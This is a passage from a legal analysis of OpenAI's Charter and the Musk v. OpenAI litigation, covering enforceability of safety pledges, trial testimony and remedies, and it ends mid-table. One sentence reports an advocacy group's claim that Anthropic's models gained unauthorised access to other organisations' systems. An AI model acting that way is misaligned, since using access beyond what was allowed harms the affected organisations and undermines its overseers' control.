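The judge does not have to answer an amicus either, even one with official authority. In the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission argued that an antitrust claim about an overlap between two companies' boards does not end just because the overlap does. They took no position on OpenAI's mission. Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's claim about the boards without mentioning the agencies.

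Delaware's filing was different because the state's attorney general could act against OpenAI herself, whatever the court made of her brief. Musk welcomed her investigation of the restructuring but told the judge that it came late and could not protect his interests, according to Law360's *United States Weighs In As Musk Responds To Delaware's Interest* (2025).

The former employees had no such power, but Musk or OpenAI could still call them as witnesses. Witnesses answer lawyers' questions and do not get to argue for a result. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were a more suitable audience for the argument that the nonprofit should keep control. Less than two weeks after filing the employees' brief, Lessig joined Hinton, Russell and others in an open letter to the attorneys general, Fortune reported.

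## Whether the Charter's safety promises are definite enough to enforce

Encode told the court that OpenAI's safety commitments were binding but did not explain how a judge would decide whether OpenAI had broken the Charter. An attorney general would face the same difficulty, because anyone who sues has to show what the Charter requires and what OpenAI did instead.

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that American courts often follow, a promise is definite enough to enforce if it gives a court a basis for finding a breach and choosing a remedy. The Charter is not a contract, but a judge would need the same basis under any legal theory.

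### The commitments clause by clause

OpenAI wrote the Charter in the first person plural and used "commit" or "committed" five times. In April 2018 "we" meant the nonprofit and its staff, because the for-profit partnership did not exist yet. OpenAI's main duty under the Charter is to humanity, but the Charter gives nobody the job of deciding whether OpenAI has met that duty.

| Commitment | What would count as a breach | Could a judge tell? |
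|---|---|---|
| Put a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity first | Favouring investors or staff over the public | Yes for plain self-enrichment, rarely otherwise |
| Minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit | Leaving an avoidable conflict in place | Often, because courts regularly examine such conflicts |
| Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Deploying AGI so that only a few people gain | Only in an extreme case |
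| Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Knowingly supplying AI for such a use | Only in an extreme case |
| Do "the research required to make AGI safe" | Abandoning safety research | Yes if the research stopped, probably not if there was too little of it |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI, and assist it | Racing on once a rival qualifies | Mainly if OpenAI itself had accepted that the rival qualified |

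The duty to humanity is hard to apply, although it sounds like the strongest of these commitments. A court can tell if a trustee has paid herself out of a child's inheritance, but humanity's interests conflict. Releasing a powerful model might help patients waiting for new drugs and also help someone design a pathogen, and the Charter has no rule for weighing these effects.

The nonprofit's directors have legal duties to the public whether or not the Charter adds any. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set conditions for the restructuring, OpenAI accepted that the directors owe duties under Delaware law to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The agreement makes a duty to the public enforceable in principle, but it does not make that duty more precise.

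The Charter's commitment to minimise conflicts of interest is easier to judge. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI has not minimised this conflict. But the attorneys general accepted the overlap in 2025, asking only for one more director who would serve solely on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI has since appointed one. A judge would be reluctant to find a breach in an arrangement that the regulators had approved.

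A plaintiff who reads the Charter as a duty to slow down must also address its clause on technical leadership, in which OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI could cite that clause to defend almost any decision to move faster.

### The promise to assist a rival

The Charter's most specific safety promise is that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. If two laboratories are close to AGI, each has a reason to skip tests that would let the other get ahead, but if one drops out, the leader can take its time.

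If OpenAI's directors had to apply this promise to Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI employees, a reasonable director could decide either way. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which suggests that its values match OpenAI's. But Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, concluded that the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money. Anthropic's safety record is also open to argument. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and safety advocates, some of them from Encode, noted that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

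The Charter does not say who makes that decision, so it falls to OpenAI's own leaders, who would be deciding whether to give up their business. OpenAI once had a safeguard for such cases. When it announced its for-profit partnership in 2019, it said only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Deciding when a rival "comes close" is no easier. OpenAI offered an example of a triggering condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A court could work with that probability and time limit, because civil juries already decide whether something is more likely than not, and experts could testify about a rival's progress. But a forecast is hard to prove wrong. A rival that failed to build AGI within two years might still have had a 60 percent chance at the start.

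OpenAI wrote that a "typical" condition for triggering the promise "might be" a better-than-even chance of success, and that it would settle the details in agreements with each project. The 50 percent threshold is therefore only an example, and a rival that passed it would not automatically trigger the promise.

The meaning of "success" depends on the Charter's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not specify whether to measure this work by wages, hours or number of occupations, or whether it includes manual labour. Two experts could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

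The rival must also get close "before we do". Not For Private Gain cited a 2026 interview in which Altman predicted that before 2027 OpenAI would have a system, at least internally, that he considered AGI. A company that expects to arrive first can say that the condition does not apply. The promise also assumes a single leader. In a letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted OpenAI's May 2025 defense of dropping its profit caps, which was that the caps had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". If three rivals each had a better-than-even chance, the Charter would not specify which one OpenAI should help.

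Even if a judge found that a rival qualified, a remedy would be difficult to design. "Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI must stop training new models, or that it must also withdraw ChatGPT. "Assisting" could mean lending staff, sharing code or handing over computers. A court could not write the necessary agreement itself, and the rival might not want one. Antitrust law also generally forbids competitors from agreeing that one of them will leave the market.

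A judge could still apply the core of the promise. If the board's minutes recorded that a rival met every condition, and the directors then voted to keep competing because investors would object to stopping, a judge could find a breach without defining "value-aligned." A judge could also ask whether the directors had ever considered if a rival qualified. A board that had studied its rivals and found none that did would be much safer in court than one that had never looked. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the promise and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

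### Whether the Charter still stands

OpenAI has not announced any change to the Charter. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the promise to assist a rival intact, but that OpenAI had given little indication of how it now regarded that promise. OpenAI used to advertise the promise, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented it, along with the profit caps, as part of a structure that gave the company the right incentives.

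Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out a newer list in April 2026: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention the Charter or repeat the promise. In the nearest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He predicts this cooperation but does not commit OpenAI to it, and OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read the document as showing that OpenAI was less concerned with AGI than it had been almost a decade earlier.

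The newer principles have begun to replace the Charter in OpenAI's public statements. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said those five principles guide its work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. This does not contradict the Charter outright, which warns only about competition late in AGI's development. But if Altman's forecast is right, OpenAI has already reached that stage.

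OpenAI would have a weak argument that the 2026 principles have replaced those of 2018, because Altman promised in the 2026 document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and OpenAI has not said that it has dropped the promise about rivals. OpenAI also referred to the Charter in both of its October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. California's requires the new company to "publish" the Charter and describes it as containing the principles the company will use. Delaware's is firmer, and Delaware News (2025) lists among OpenAI's commitments "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the company's mission.

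Neither wording clearly prevents OpenAI from editing the Charter. California's agreement requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission, but it does not require notice of a change to the Charter. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address. OpenAI might argue that this means whatever text is there at the time. The attorney general could reply that both sides meant the text as it stood in October 2025, which seems the more natural reading.

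### Purpose or strategy

The Charter may lack legal force even though its text has not changed. It does not have the status of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation under state law, and its opening lines say it reflects "the strategy we've refined over the past two years". The word "strategy" matters because courts generally let directors choose and change a strategy, but do not let a charity's directors abandon its purpose.

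Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that their decision served the corporation. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the 1991 case that Encode and OpenAI both cited, the Delaware Supreme Court showed similar restraint towards people who run charities. If OpenAI's directors released a model after brief testing because they believed a less careful rival was about to take the lead, a judge who disagreed would probably still defer to them. The presumption fails if the directors were uninformed, acted in bad faith or had a conflict of interest. Directors who owned shares in OpenAI could have such a conflict when voting on whether to assist a rival.

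Scholars of nonprofit law have stressed that a charity cannot easily give up its purpose. Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), called a nonprofit's purpose "a binding commitment made to the public". In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, she and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz argued that a charity may abandon the purpose governing its assets only in "extraordinary circumstances", and that none existed in OpenAI's case. Horwitz told Fortune (2024) that when the charitable and commercial sides of a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. She said that the board was primarily responsible for ensuring this, followed by regulators and judges.

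These arguments help someone enforce the Charter only if its promises are part of the nonprofit's purpose. The promise to protect humanity's interests probably is, because it restates the mission. The promise to assist a rival looks more like a strategy for reducing one danger. Directors could reasonably conclude that a different strategy would work better, but they would find it harder to defend ignoring the danger altogether.

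Courts are even more cautious when the language is vague. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a securities fraud claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code he promoted. The judges considered such codes "inherently aspirational". Most of the Charter resembles that ethics code, although "we commit to stop competing" is more definite than a general statement about integrity, and the Hewlett-Packard case was about misleading investors. Moving the Charter's language into a certificate of incorporation would give it legal status without making it clearer. Anthropic's certificate, for example, contains its public benefit purpose, but a judge would still have to decide what "responsibly" means.

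### How the Charter could still count in court

The Charter is most useful as evidence of what OpenAI's certificate of incorporation means. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), lawyers, AI researchers and former employees told the attorneys general that building AGI was not OpenAI's mission, because the certificate defines its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The Charter supports this reading, since OpenAI wrote there that it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in building safe and beneficial AGI. That sentence would be a strong answer if OpenAI told a court that its purpose required it to build AGI first, but it would not prove that OpenAI had to help any particular rival.

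OpenAI also wrote the Charter into legally binding agreements. It announced in 2019 that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, and that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the Charter first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. According to Not For Private Gain's letter of May 2025, the operating agreement of the company that later replaced the partnership gave the mission and "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

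These terms mainly protected OpenAI from its investors. If it had stopped competing to help a rival, an investor who had signed the agreement could hardly have complained about lost profits. Making OpenAI keep the promise was harder, because members of the public had not signed anything. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could enforce the Charter indirectly, since they supervised the nonprofit's directors and the nonprofit managed the company.

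That argument weakened when the public benefit corporation took over in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the attorneys general's insistence on the Charter and quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group acknowledged that the promise to assist a rival would legally bind the new company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it is not. The certificate does require directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". If deciding whether to stop racing is such an issue, the directors could not refuse to stop merely because shareholders would lose money, though they could still decide that continuing served the mission better.

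OpenAI's statements to regulators would make it awkward for the company to dismiss the Charter as just a web page. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers cited "the Nonprofit's Charter" as the source of its mission and used the Charter's definition of AGI. They also quoted the company's promise to investors that its duty to the mission "take[s] precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", but replaced the sentence's reference to the Charter's principles with an ellipsis. The lawyers may only have been shortening the quotation, but the full sentence would help a plaintiff more than the edited one.

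Statements to staff could serve as similar evidence, since the former employees said they had joined because of the Charter. A donor who gave after April 2018 expressly to support the Charter's safety aims would have a stronger case, based on the terms of the gift. But OpenAI has described its mission inconsistently. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company removed "safely" when it restructured. A plaintiff could argue that the earlier versions show how OpenAI really understood its purpose, while OpenAI could argue that the changes prove the wording was never fixed.

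The scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that OpenAI's commercial arm might put profit ahead of the charity's purpose if OpenAI did not follow nonprofit and tax law. To protect that purpose, they thought it "imperative that some government authority remain alert".

### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI made a much more definite safety promise in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to keep AI systems far more intelligent than people under human control, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

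A judge could measure whether OpenAI kept this promise. OpenAI's contracts and records would show how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, and its usage logs would show how much went to alignment research. But the pledge was for 20 percent of what OpenAI had at the time, so if its computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI could also argue that it had until July 2027 to deliver, and that other teams' work on alignment counted.

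But a clear breach of the pledge would not give anyone a right to the computers. OpenAI made the pledge in a public announcement, and the public gave nothing in return, so there was no ordinary contract. The pledge was also not in the certificate of incorporation, and directors generally have discretion over how a corporation divides its resources. An attorney general could cite the broken pledge as evidence that OpenAI was neglecting its purpose, but would still have to prove the neglect.

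A researcher who turned down another job to join the team might have the best private claim. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a clear promise even without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. The researcher might recover lost earnings, but a court would be very unlikely to order OpenAI to spend a fifth of its 2023 computing power on alignment.

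## What the trial heard about breach and what orders Musk sought

In the spring of 2026, a jury heard evidence that OpenAI had neglected safety, though the case was about money and control. People who run a charity breach a charitable trust when they use its property for something other than the trust's purpose, or let insiders profit from it improperly. A charity may own a business to pay for its work, so owning one is not in itself a breach. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk accused the defendants of breaching the trust by "effectively converting OpenAI into a for-profit, closed source entity". Most of the reported testimony concerned the for-profit part of that charge.

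### Rival accounts of the for-profit company

Musk testified first, on 28 April. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) quoted him as saying, "It's not OK to steal a charity." His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. The Picassos would be the staff and intellectual property that OpenAI had moved into its for-profit partnership, along with the rights it later granted to Microsoft. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Musk dated the theft to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained wider rights to OpenAI's technology.

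OpenAI argued that the business funded the mission. Altman testified on 12 May that only a for-profit structure could raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Brockman, who testified on 4 and 5 May, denied breaching any duty to humanity and said the current structure had produced "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history". Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, told the court that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, Piedmont Exedra reported.

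That figure is good evidence against the claim that the charity lost everything, but it doesn't settle the claim of breach, because a charity can be rich and still have abandoned its purpose. OpenAI therefore also needed to show that the business was carrying out that purpose. A weakness in Musk's account was that without outside investors, OpenAI might have had little to steal. His own proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla suggests that he didn't think donations would be enough either.

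Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI is not organised for anyone's private gain, so Musk's lawyers asked what the founders had gained. Brockman put his stake at nearly $30 billion. In 2017 he had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and Musk's lawyer pressed him on why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called such questions "theatrical grandstanding". A charity may pay its staff, and the size of Brockman's stake does not prove the pay was improper. A court would want to know what the shares were worth when he received them and whether people with nothing to gain had approved the award.

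Altman and Brockman damaged Musk's claim to be defending the public when they said he had objected to losing control, not to profit. Altman testified that Musk had wanted "total control" of any for-profit at the start and had promised to reduce it over time, which Altman doubted he would do. When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children, Wang reported. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment".

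Two witnesses who might have been expected to help Musk gave no evidence of the promise he needed to prove. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had helped remove Altman in 2023, testified on 11 May that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he said. He also estimated his own stake at about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to defend the structure. Shivon Zilis, who has four children with Musk, had no such reason, but she conceded on 6 May that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to do without a for-profit subsidiary. As a director, she had also voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk called the theft.

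Zilis did have a complaint about Altman, who had proposed that OpenAI buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he and Brockman had a financial interest. They disclosed the interest and did not vote, but Zilis thought the deal "super out of left field" because Helion had not yet shown that it could produce power at scale. Her evidence would have been relevant to the self-dealing claim, but the judge had dismissed that claim in 2025 because neither Zilis nor Musk had standing to bring it.

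### The experts on how charities behave

Musk's expert on nonprofit governance was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He testified on 7 May that the nonprofit had twice given up significant value, in the 2023 Microsoft investment and the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it got in return. Jackson asked him whether a lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that if the board had done its job, OpenAI could have had more. His opinions assumed that Molo would prove the underlying facts through other witnesses' evidence.

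OpenAI responded with three experts on 13 May. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, examined the 100 largest American charities and found that 92 percent had for-profit subsidiaries. He said most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI had over its own. He also said a subsidiary could be larger than its parent, citing the trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey chocolate company. John Coates, a professor at Harvard Law School, disputed Schizer's view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly and said Schizer had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions.

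Hemel's evidence shows that OpenAI's form is ordinary. The Hershey comparison helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because the chocolate company earns the money and the school does the charitable work. OpenAI's subsidiary does both, having taken over the laboratory's staff and research. The people who decide how to carry out the charity's purpose therefore also have to earn a return, a problem that a school funded by a chocolate company does not face in the same way.

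The third expert, the forensic accountant Louis Dudney, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. If that is right, Musk could not complain that people had taken his $38 million for themselves, but he could still object to what happened to the things it had paid for, if the trust covered them too.

### Altman's removal and the safety reviews

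OpenAI's defence relied on the nonprofit's control of the business, so the nonprofit directors' attempt to use that control by firing Altman in November 2023 became important evidence. He was back within days. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, said in video testimony played on 7 May that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said the board's main way of fulfilling its mandate to oversee the for-profit company was in question. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, another former director, also testified by video about the firing.

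McCauley said the firing coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares, the staff began to side with Altman, and Microsoft worked to restore the previous arrangement. The board then reversed itself, and the members who opposed Altman stepped down. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied on 11 May that he had demanded Altman's return and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

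This was Musk's best evidence that the nonprofit had less control in practice than on paper. It does not prove a breach, since directors may change their minds about a chief executive for good reasons, and Sutskever said he had come to regret his own vote. But it weakens the argument that the public could rely on the nonprofit to restrain the business when safety and money conflicted.

The trial also heard about OpenAI's safety practices, mostly those involving its deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in video testimony played on 6 May that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. TokenFeed, a site that summarises technology news, reported that Murati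 had made sure the model went through the board anyway. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If that was the same model, Murati's evidence shows that Altman made a false statement about a review, but not that he released the model without one.

Musk's lawyers called as a witness Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI. She was one of the twelve former employees whose friend-of-the-court brief the judge had refused in 2025, and on 7 May she told the jury some of what she had been unable to tell the court in that brief. She said OpenAI had become more focused on products while she worked there. In 2024 it dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the superalignment team also ended. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after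 Altman's return had less experience with safety than those they replaced.

In Campbell's most specific example, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. She did not think that model posed a great risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

She conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that building AGI would probably take a lot of money, although she said that large amounts of computing power were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These answers are consistent if the mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

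Schizer connected these episodes to charity law. He said that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission and that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a required review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. "What matters is the process issue," he testified. A jury could apply that standard without knowing anything about AI, because it would only have to decide whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure. But one missed review would be weak evidence that a charity had abandoned its purpose. Musk would have needed to show a pattern, and the testimony described two incidents and two disbanded teams.

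Other evidence on safety concerned people's attitudes more than their practices. Sutskever had worried that Altman's conduct was not conducive to developing AI safely. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified on 13 May that the company was deeply committed to safety. Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 for warning him that a race to build AGI would be unsafe, and Achiam's colleagues afterwards gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Under cross-examination, Achiam admitted that he held OpenAI shares worth more than $10 million.

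Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He was a poor witness for that principle because he owned a for-profit AI company. He also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" were, though xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

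### Why the jury heard nothing from Russell about extinction

Musk's only expert witness on AI was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had supported Encode's filing in 2024. On 30 April, before the jurors came in, OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to bar him from testifying about extinction or other catastrophes. Molo objected that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury. "We all could die because of AI," he said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

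Gonzalez Rogers sided with OpenAI. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. She accepted that the risks existed and that safety was an issue in the case, but said "there are boundaries". She also said the risks had not stopped Musk from building a company "in the exact same space", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

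The ruling makes sense for the claim she was trying, because liability depended on whether OpenAI's leaders had diverted a charity's assets, not on whether AI is dangerous. Testimony about human extinction could also have turned jurors against an AI company for reasons unrelated to its use of donations. Molo's objection still has some force, because the founders chose a nonprofit partly out of fear of what AI might do. A juror who does not know how serious that fear was may see the choice as a detail of corporate form.

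Russell testified on 4 May within these limits. The risks he listed included discrimination, job losses, misinformation, threats to cybersecurity, chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. He told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage", and that there was a tension between pursuing AGI and safety. His larger concerns about existential threats did not come out in open court, according to *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. But Musk had already told the jurors that AI "could also kill everyone".

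eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* observed that Russell's evidence did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment. It would have fallen short even without the limit, because a general tension between speed and safety affects every company in the field, including xAI. Murati and Campbell came closest to showing a specific breach, because they could say what OpenAI had done with particular models. The judge's ruling did not exclude their evidence, because it was about whether OpenAI's leaders followed their own rules and told each other the truth.

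### The claim that Microsoft helped

Musk's remaining claim against Microsoft was that it had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty by OpenAI's leaders, who would owe that duty if they held his donations in trust. California law requires proof that the defendant knew, and did not just vaguely suspect, that the specific conduct was a breach, and that it gave substantial help or encouragement. A jury may infer that knowledge from circumstances. Microsoft argued that it had not intended to assist a breach, but Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the law does not require intent as a separate element.

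Microsoft's billions had clearly helped the for-profit company, so Microsoft argued before trial about what it had known. The judge relied on several internal documents when she let the claim go to trial.

| Date | What Microsoft wrote or received | Value as evidence of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | A presentation describes OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and names Musk as a founder | Shows that Microsoft knew the mission, but not that it knew of any terms on donations |
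| March 2018 | After Altman shares plans for a commercial venture, chief technology officer Kevin Scott asks whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans" | Shows that he saw a possible conflict with donors' wishes more than a year before Microsoft invested |
| October 2020 | Notes of an executives' meeting record a wish not "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", presumably, OpenAI | Suggests unease about Microsoft's influence, though the notes are cryptic |
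| February 2022 | Altman shares restructuring plans, one aim of which is to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk" | Shows that Microsoft knew control by a charity created a legal risk for the business |

Scott wrote that he could not imagine the donors had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk made nearly the same complaint when he sued six years later. But Scott was guessing at what donors believed, and he doesn't appear to have known of any condition that Musk had set. The 2022 document is closer to a legal warning. "Private benefit" is a term from charity tax law, which forbids charities to serve private interests, so the plan could be read as an effort to escape that rule or to comply with it.

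Microsoft pointed to its contracts, in which OpenAI had assured it in 2019, 2021 and 2023 that their agreements would not break any obligation to a third party. On 13 May two Microsoft executives testified that they had investigated before investing and found no sign of an agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary. Nadella said that he and Musk "have each other's phone numbers" but that Musk had never raised concerns with him.

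In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and the notes from the following month record Nadella saying that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Nadella evidently knew that Musk was unhappy, but that doesn't mean he knew of any legal right Musk had as a donor. Since there was no gift document, Microsoft could not have found such a right by looking harder.

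Musk's claim against Microsoft depended on his claim against OpenAI, because Microsoft could not have aided a breach unless Altman and Brockman had committed one. Musk also could not use it to challenge the release of GPT-4 in India, because Microsoft had not promised him or the public anything about OpenAI's safety reviews.

### The injunction and the bid for OpenAI

Long before the trial, Musk had asked for an order to stop the conversion and freeze any transfer of OpenAI's important assets, including its intellectual property. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing on 4 February 2025, the judge called it a "stretch" for Musk to claim he would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Irreparable harm is harm that a court could not put right later, usually because money would not make up for it.

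At that hearing, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had competed unfairly by raising tax-subsidised money to develop technology and then moving the technology into for-profit companies, while its competitors had to manage without the subsidy. Gonzalez Rogers restated this as a taxpayer issue, saying that people should not get a tax deduction for giving to a nonprofit that can then use the money for a for-profit enterprise. The lawyers agreed. Her version was better because a rival can usually measure lost business in money, while the public cannot easily recover a subsidy after a charity has become something else. In her March order, she called this harm to the public "significant and irreparable".

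In the same order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that a transfer put the purposes in OpenAI's certificates at risk. Both findings depended on the existence of a trust, and the court did not mention the danger of AI in either.

Six days after the hearing, on 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyers sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for all its assets on behalf of a group of buyers. OpenAI put the letter before the judge, arguing that Musk could not both insist that the assets stay where they were and try to buy them. His lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant". The judge did not need to consider the bid because Musk had not met his burden anyway, but she thought it weakened his claim of irreparable harm. Offering cash for an asset puts a price on it, which makes it harder to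 argue that money could not compensate for its loss.

The bid was of some use to the charity. If OpenAI's nonprofit was going to give up control anyway, a rival offer gave its directors and the attorneys general a figure to compare with the terms. The $200 billion stake that Microsoft's lawyer described 15 months later was worth about twice the offer, though much of the difference could reflect the business's growth in the meantime. But selling everything to a competitor would have been an odd way to protect a charity's purpose, and it contradicted Encode's argument that no price could make up for the loss of control.

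### What a win would have brought

By the time of the trial, Musk was asking for money, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring. When testimony on liability ended, the judge had not yet ruled on how far Musk could pursue the orders that did not involve money.

Musk sought up to $134 billion, although The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* gave the figure as $150 billion. He could ask for so much after donating $38 million because his claim was for disgorgement, which requires defendants to give up what they gained from a wrong, however little the plaintiff lost. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, reached his figure by tracing part of OpenAI's value back to Musk's contributions. The $134 billion is about $3,500 for every dollar Musk gave, or roughly 16 percent of the $852 billion valuation the press reported during the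 trial.

A calculation like this depends on how much of a company's present value is credited to its earliest support. Musk gave money when OpenAI had few other backers, and Brockman agreed that Musk's name had lent it credibility and helped to attract staff. On one view, all of OpenAI's later growth depended on that early support. But other donors supplied most of the charitable contributions, and Microsoft put in $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT, which made the company famous, appeared more than two years after Musk's last payment. There is no obvious way to divide the credit among the contributors, and small changes in Musk's share would move the total by billions.

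The parties never fully argued the point. Wazzan took the stand on 18 May as the first witness on remedies, while the jury was still deliberating. About an hour into his testimony, the clerk interrupted to say the jury had reached a verdict.

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk said he wanted none of the money for himself and that it should go to OpenAI's charity. This suited his legal theory, since property wrongly taken from a trust should go back to the trust. It also partly answered the California attorney general's office, which had written a year earlier that he seemed to want the charitable assets for his own use. He still stood to gain as a competitor, because a payment that large would have hurt OpenAI's business whoever received it.

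The change also made the sum harder to interpret. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the operating company, so if that company had paid it $100 billion, the nonprofit's shares might have lost about $25 billion in value. Money from Microsoft, or from Altman and Brockman personally, would have been a clearer gain.

Bloomberg described Musk's request as one to undo the 2025 conversion, but that would only have brought back the capped-profit company, with Microsoft's investments still in it. To restore the laboratory that Musk said he had paid for, the judge would have had to undo transactions going back to 2019, involving investors and employees who were not defendants.

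None of these orders would have required OpenAI to adopt a safety practice.

| Order sought | Direct effect | Possible effect on safety |
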